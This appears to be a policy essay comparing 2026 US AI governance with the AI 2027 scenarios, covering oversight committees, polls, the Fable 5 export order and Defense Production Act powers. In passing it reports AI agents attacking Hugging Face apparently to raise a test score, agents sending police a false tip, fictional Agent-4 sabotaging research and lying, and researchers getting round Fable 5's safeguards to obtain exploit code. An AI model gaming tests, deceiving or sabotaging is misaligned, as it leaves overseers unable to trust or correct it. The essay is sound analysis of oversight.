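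The accord still has some value. It explicitly requires companies to monitor alignment, and it applies during training, whereas the administration's voluntary testing framework covers only the period before deployment. An outside auditor who read OpenBrain's alignment memo in September would have known about it a month before the *New York Times* did. The December meeting also shows that officials followed up, which they might easily not have done.

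### A board committee compared with the Oversight Committee

Both the accord and *AI 2027* give the final say on safety problems to a committee, but they are very different committees.

| | Board committee under the accord | Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent directors of one company | Company leaders and government officials |
| Origin | A voluntary promise | An amended government contract |
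| Task | Receive reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | Decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 |
| Evidence | Reports from company staff and from internal and external auditors | Competing arguments from OpenBrain's researchers and executives |
| The government's part | None on the committee; officials meet the companies separately | Several seats |

The board committee has a clear advantage over the Oversight Committee, which hears from people inside OpenBrain who have already taken sides. Directors under the accord would also hear from an outside auditor. These directors are supposed to be independent, so the executives whose project was in trouble would not vote on it.

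But directors are responsible for the interests of one company, and they cannot negotiate with China or make a competitor slow down. If stopping would give a rival the lead, they have a stronger reason to continue than an official who could stop the rival too. The joint committee in *AI 2027* has the same problem until the president consolidates the other companies' computing power.

The directors must ensure that the company remedies any problem the auditors find. A board committee could record OpenBrain's quick retraining of Agent-4 as a remedy, even though it only hides the problem, and still keep every promise in the accord. The four layers don't specify when a company must stop using a system or who has to prove that it is safe.

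The term "deployment" is another weak point in the accord, as it was in OpenBrain's promise to the British government. The accord does not specify whether a model that a company uses only for its own research counts as deployed. A careful auditor would probably treat it as covered, but the company chooses the auditor.

Of the fictional accounts, the one closest to these events is the LessWrong article about Anthropic's pause, in which Washington leaves the company alone.

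### What voters wanted

Officials were not following public opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, in which 55 per cent of 1,277 American adults said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. Asked to choose, 73 per cent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. An AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

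Voters were less willing to fall behind than the 73 per cent suggests. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 adults conducted in the same month. Most wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop, and most thought America had to develop AI faster than China. These views are consistent if people expect China to slow down too, or if they think America's lead is large enough to give some of it up. A president could cite the CBS survey to justify refusing a pause or the Reuters/Ipsos poll to justify backing one.

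Congress did little before the elections. The House was in recess until November, and by mid-September Congress had essentially run out of time to pass a law before the vote, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll figure combines two subjects, however, and people who oppose data centres because of noise or higher electricity bills do not necessarily want officials to control a company's unreleased models.

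The results of campaign spending are similarly mixed. Public First, a funding group backed partly by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, although many of those had safe seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* also reports that Leading the Future helped to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a primary. Bores told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

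The new Democratic majorities cannot easily overrule the president. Democrats hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republicans. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this as a chance for light-touch rules, because stricter ones would have to survive a veto.

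Without the president, Congress can only ask questions. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five leading AI companies to report safety and misalignment incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. From January they will be able to issue subpoenas. Members of both parties have also formed a caucus to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Legislators would then have roughly the same powers as in *AI 2027*, where they can summon OpenBrain's staff but cannot decide what to do about Agent-4.

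States have moved faster, and laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will probably keep setting the minimum that companies must meet. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He told a panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Measures like his would help officials learn of a danger but would not give states a role in deciding whether a company should stop.

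Gold described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting at the United Nations in September that AI should accelerate without ground rules from governments. This also resembles *AI 2027*, in which foreign leaders demand a pause but have no say in the vote.

### Would a worse incident change this?

A defender of the scenarios can reply that nothing in 2026 was as serious as Agent-4. The agents that attacked Hugging Face appeared to be trying to raise their score on a test, and OpenAI could still switch them off. Officials who were unconcerned by those agents might still intervene if a system were designing its own successor, as Agent-4 was.

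Some evidence suggests that officials would want to intervene. Kratsios said the government had the tools and had used them, and the June order shows how fast it can move. The National Law Review's analysis of the new Congress says that comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident", which implies that such an incident could make it possible. The think tank IFP, in a study of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, expects politicians and the public to demand action if serious risks start to appear. The White House also became stricter about disclosure in October, after Anthropic revealed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. The White House said that notifying the government and fixing such problems was "not optional".

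The reply confuses how dangerous a system is with how dangerous it looks. Agent-4 has not attacked anybody when the memo leaks, so if officials respond to visible harm, the events of 2026 should have moved them more than the memo would. The 2026 scenario avoids this problem because the hospital deaths come before the leak. *AI 2027* has no such event and relies on the leak, job losses and fear of a much more capable system. Those could be enough, since a country where AI does most of its own research would be more frightened, but the evidence from 2026 does not show that they would be.

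A stronger defence is that officials in 2026 never faced a company that refused to stop. OpenAI paused on its own, so the White House had no need to order a pause. OpenBrain's leaders want to continue after their own researchers warn them. An administration that says "if you can't control it, then don't do it" would have to decide how to respond to a company that could not control its system but continued anyway. Sacks said such companies should "step aside for people who can", but he did not say who would make them do so.

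If an incident did change officials' minds, they might choose a bad policy. IFP warns that a government under sudden pressure could adopt poorly reasoned or draconian measures, such as a ban on AI data centres. That would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems. It would not affect a system like Agent-4 that was already running in data centres built years before.

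## Could officials impose a pause or a resumption?

Officials who wanted to stop Agent-4, or to restart it after OpenBrain had switched it off, would need the legal power to do so. In the scenarios, officials amend a contract to gain a say in a company's decisions, order an AI system shut down, and use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to move computing power between companies. The companies in *AI 2027* agree to what the White House wants, so officials don't have to go to court. A real company might sue, and even a fast lawsuit takes weeks, during which Agent-4 could make years of progress.

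### Seats on a committee

Creating the Oversight Committee by amending a contract raises the fewest legal problems. Officials and a company can generally amend their agreement if both consent, without a new law or a judge's permission, so they could set up such a committee within days.

If OpenBrain refused, officials could not simply give themselves a role in its management. They could threaten to cancel its contracts or to stop other contractors from using its products, and it would probably give in. It is less clear whether the government could enforce the committee's votes if the company later changed its mind. If the committee voted to switch off Agent-4 and OpenBrain kept it running, the government could end the contract or sue. But courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding money, which would not stop Agent-4.

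### An order to switch a system off

In the 2026 scenario, the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of Agent-4. The closest real equivalent is the order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for about 18 days in June 2026.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was offered to the general public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got round those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received the letter barring foreign nationals from both models. The company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. A US official confirmed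 that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic considered the fault minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

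The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get an export licence, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order's legality therefore depended largely on whether answering a foreigner's prompt releases the technology behind the answer.

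Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading "a considerable stretch". Users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Rozenshtein suggests that certain answers might count as controlled technology, such as those that would help someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter covered all use of the two models by foreigners, whatever they asked. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

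The courts had little time to settle the question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

An order like this would hardly affect Agent-4. OpenBrain has not put the system on sale, and its American employees could keep using it. The order might exclude the foreign staff who had passed security clearance, while 300,000 copies of Agent-4 kept working. The president could instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many American sanctions, but that law concerns dealings with a foreign connection. Harvard Law Review thought it gave the Fable order even weaker support than the export rules did.

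The law that Congress passes after the hospital deaths in the 2026 scenario does not clearly help the government either. It requires companies to hand over their models for testing, which is different from letting officials terminate them. OpenBrain could therefore have a good case against the president's order. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress will have to create a framework with standards and a defined process.

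A company might obey an order even if it has a good case against it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the order but said it was complying. Both sides also wanted a quick settlement. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible".

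Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls after his department reviewed the risk of "diversion", as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

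This procedure suits a fault that someone can demonstrate and repair. If officials treated Agent-4 the same way, they would stop it until OpenBrain had removed the warning signs, then let the company continue. The quick fixes in the race ending would meet that condition.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president the powers that matter most for moving computing resources. The president can require a company to accept an order that serves national defence and fill it before its other orders, and can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

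The Pentagon could, for instance, use a priority order to buy computing time that a data-centre company had promised to a film studio, and Section 707 would protect the company from having to pay the studio damages. Officials might use an allocation order to reserve 30 per cent of the capacity of every large data centre for defence work. Agencies routinely place priority orders for military equipment but rarely use allocation, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the allocation power extends.

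The original act also let the government requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers let officials redirect a data centre's work, but do not clearly let them take the building and its chips. In *AI 2027*, the government has a contingency plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. That plan therefore has a weaker legal basis than a plan to make those companies sell computing time.

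Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under "voluntary agreements" that help provide for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose.

In June 2026, Trump invoked this section to let munitions makers work together in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The AI companies that asked for an antitrust exemption that autumn wanted similar protection, so a willing White House could have explored this route without waiting for Congress. It would be an unusual use of a law meant to increase production, and someone suing the companies could argue that slower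 AI research does nothing for national defence.

A voluntary agreement also takes a long time to prepare. In CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the Pentagon official responsible says he had been working on the munitions agreement since about September, nine months earlier. If officials had begun a similar agreement for AI when the memo leaked in October 2027, and it had taken as long, it would have been ready in July 2028, three months after OpenBrain builds the superintelligent Safer-4.

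Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The act lapsed for a time in autumn 2025, and Congressional Research Service (2026) gives its next expiry date as 30 September 2026, with a bill pending to extend it by five years. On 22 October 2026, Trump invoked the act to support oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). He used section 303 (Akin, *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act*, 2026), which is not one of the act's permanent provisions. The administration was therefore treating the act as in force three weeks after the expiry date, so Congress had probably extended it. This evidence is only indirect, and a company resisting an order would check the expiry date first.

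The Defense Production Act's provisions on voluntary agreements and protection from damages have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). During a lapse in the Act's temporary powers, officials could still help willing companies coordinate a slowdown, but they could not place new priority orders or allocate computing power.

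### If the chief executives refused

The compute consolidation in the slowdown ending avoids the political and legal "nightmare" that *AI 2027* warns of, because the rival chief executives consent.

If the companies refused, they could make several legal arguments. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A rival that used a data centre solely to train its own models could claim it had no computing time to sell. Officials can override this exception or use allocation instead, but a judge might then have to decide whether a defence production law lets the president close five companies' most important projects for the benefit of a sixth. The companies could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property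 it takes.

The courts ruled quickly in the most famous American case on a seizure of this kind. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A federal judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman had claimed general presidential powers instead of relying on a particular law, so a president who could cite the DPA would start from a stronger position.

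At Agent-4's pace, a 55-day court case would span nearly eight years of ordinary progress, so control of the computers during the case might matter more than who was right. Truman's government kept the steel mills almost until the end of its case because higher courts suspended the first ruling against it. If the White House could keep the rivals' computing power in the same way, OpenBrain might use it to train a new model before the government lost the case. If a judge froze the transfer in November 2027, OpenBrain would have to wait while DeepCent caught up.

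The five rivals add 30 percentage points to OpenBrain's 20 per cent share of the world's AI computing power. If each rival's contribution were equal and two refused, OpenBrain would have 38 per cent instead of 50. If all five refused, it would have twice as much computing power as DeepCent instead of five times as much. Even with all 50 per cent and the help of American cyberattacks, OpenBrain has only a modest advantage in research speed by February 2028. Without the rivals' share, it might have had none. The slowdown ending therefore depends heavily on the chief executives' consent, or on a court that lets the transfer go ahead while they challenge it.

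### Ordering a company to restart

Forcing the company to resume work would be harder than shutting it down, because officials would need it to do something well, not just stop. How hard it would be would depend on what they wanted from the company.

| What officials might demand | Could an order secure it? |
|---|---|
| Access to a model the company already sells | Probably, since this is an existing service with a price |
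| Delivery of a system promised in a contract | Probably, if the system exists; otherwise the government may get only money |
| Use of an internal system such as Agent-4 | Doubtful, because the company has never sold it |
| A retrained version without certain safeguards | Doubtful, because the company could argue that this is a new product |
| Research towards a more capable model | Hardly, because the result depends on willing researchers |

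A priority order works best for something the government can describe and the company can deliver by a certain date, and nobody can guarantee the date of a research breakthrough. Section 101 of the Defense Production Act also excludes employment contracts from the orders the president can impose, so he could not use it to keep a researcher in a job. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, would protect researchers who resigned.

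The DPA's penalty for wilfully disobeying an order is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a leading AI company. An executive might take the threat of prison seriously, but it would not necessarily persuade the staff.

Researchers who stayed could still work badly on purpose. Experiments often fail for innocent reasons, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether a researcher was holding back or stuck. Agent-4's makers had the same difficulty detecting its sabotage. A government that distrusted the staff might bring in its own experts, but the best-qualified people would often be those who knew most about the danger.

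Restarting a finished system would be easier. Suppose OpenBrain had switched off Agent-4 but kept its weights. If officials obtained the weights and a data centre, engineers from outside the company might get Agent-4 running, and it could then do most of the research itself. The government would still need a lawful way to take the weights, but it would need help from only a few people who understood OpenBrain's software. A government could therefore override a company's pause more easily once AI does most of the research, which is also when a pause may matter most.

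A company that feared a forced restart could delete the model's weights, but it could not then study what had gone wrong. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, saved copies exposed Agent-4's lies. Giving copies to independent researchers would preserve the evidence, but it would also give officials another place to look for the weights.

### Giving the work to a competitor

If a government cannot make one company do the work, it can pay another to do it. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was not about a pause, but it shows how officials might push a reluctant company aside. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude to the military but would not give up its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February, Dario Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove those limits.

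In March, the government instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, allowing it to stop contractors from using the company's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California rejected one of the designations as unlawful and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

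An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered the company's actions more important than its motives. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the military considered necessary. Officials might use the same reasoning against a company that withdrew a model from the military because it had found signs of misalignment. But the court was not considering such a case, and a judge might treat a documented safety problem differently.

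Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government was still opposing that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse argued that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). More than eight months after the designations, the case was still unresolved, and the Pentagon had meanwhile been removing Claude from its systems.

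The designations took work away from Anthropic but did not make it drop its limits. A government that mainly wants a powerful AI system may only need to change suppliers. In the 2026 scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors start the year only a month behind it. Switching to one of them would set the government back by roughly a month, less time than the Supreme Court took to decide the steel case, and the competitor's staff would be willing to do the work.

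In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind it, while China's DeepCent is only two months behind when the memo leaks. If OpenBrain paused then, turning to another American company might put the United States behind China, so the president would have more reason to try to make OpenBrain restart. That reason would be stronger still if the government had already moved the other companies' computing power to OpenBrain, because no American competitor would be left to take over the work.
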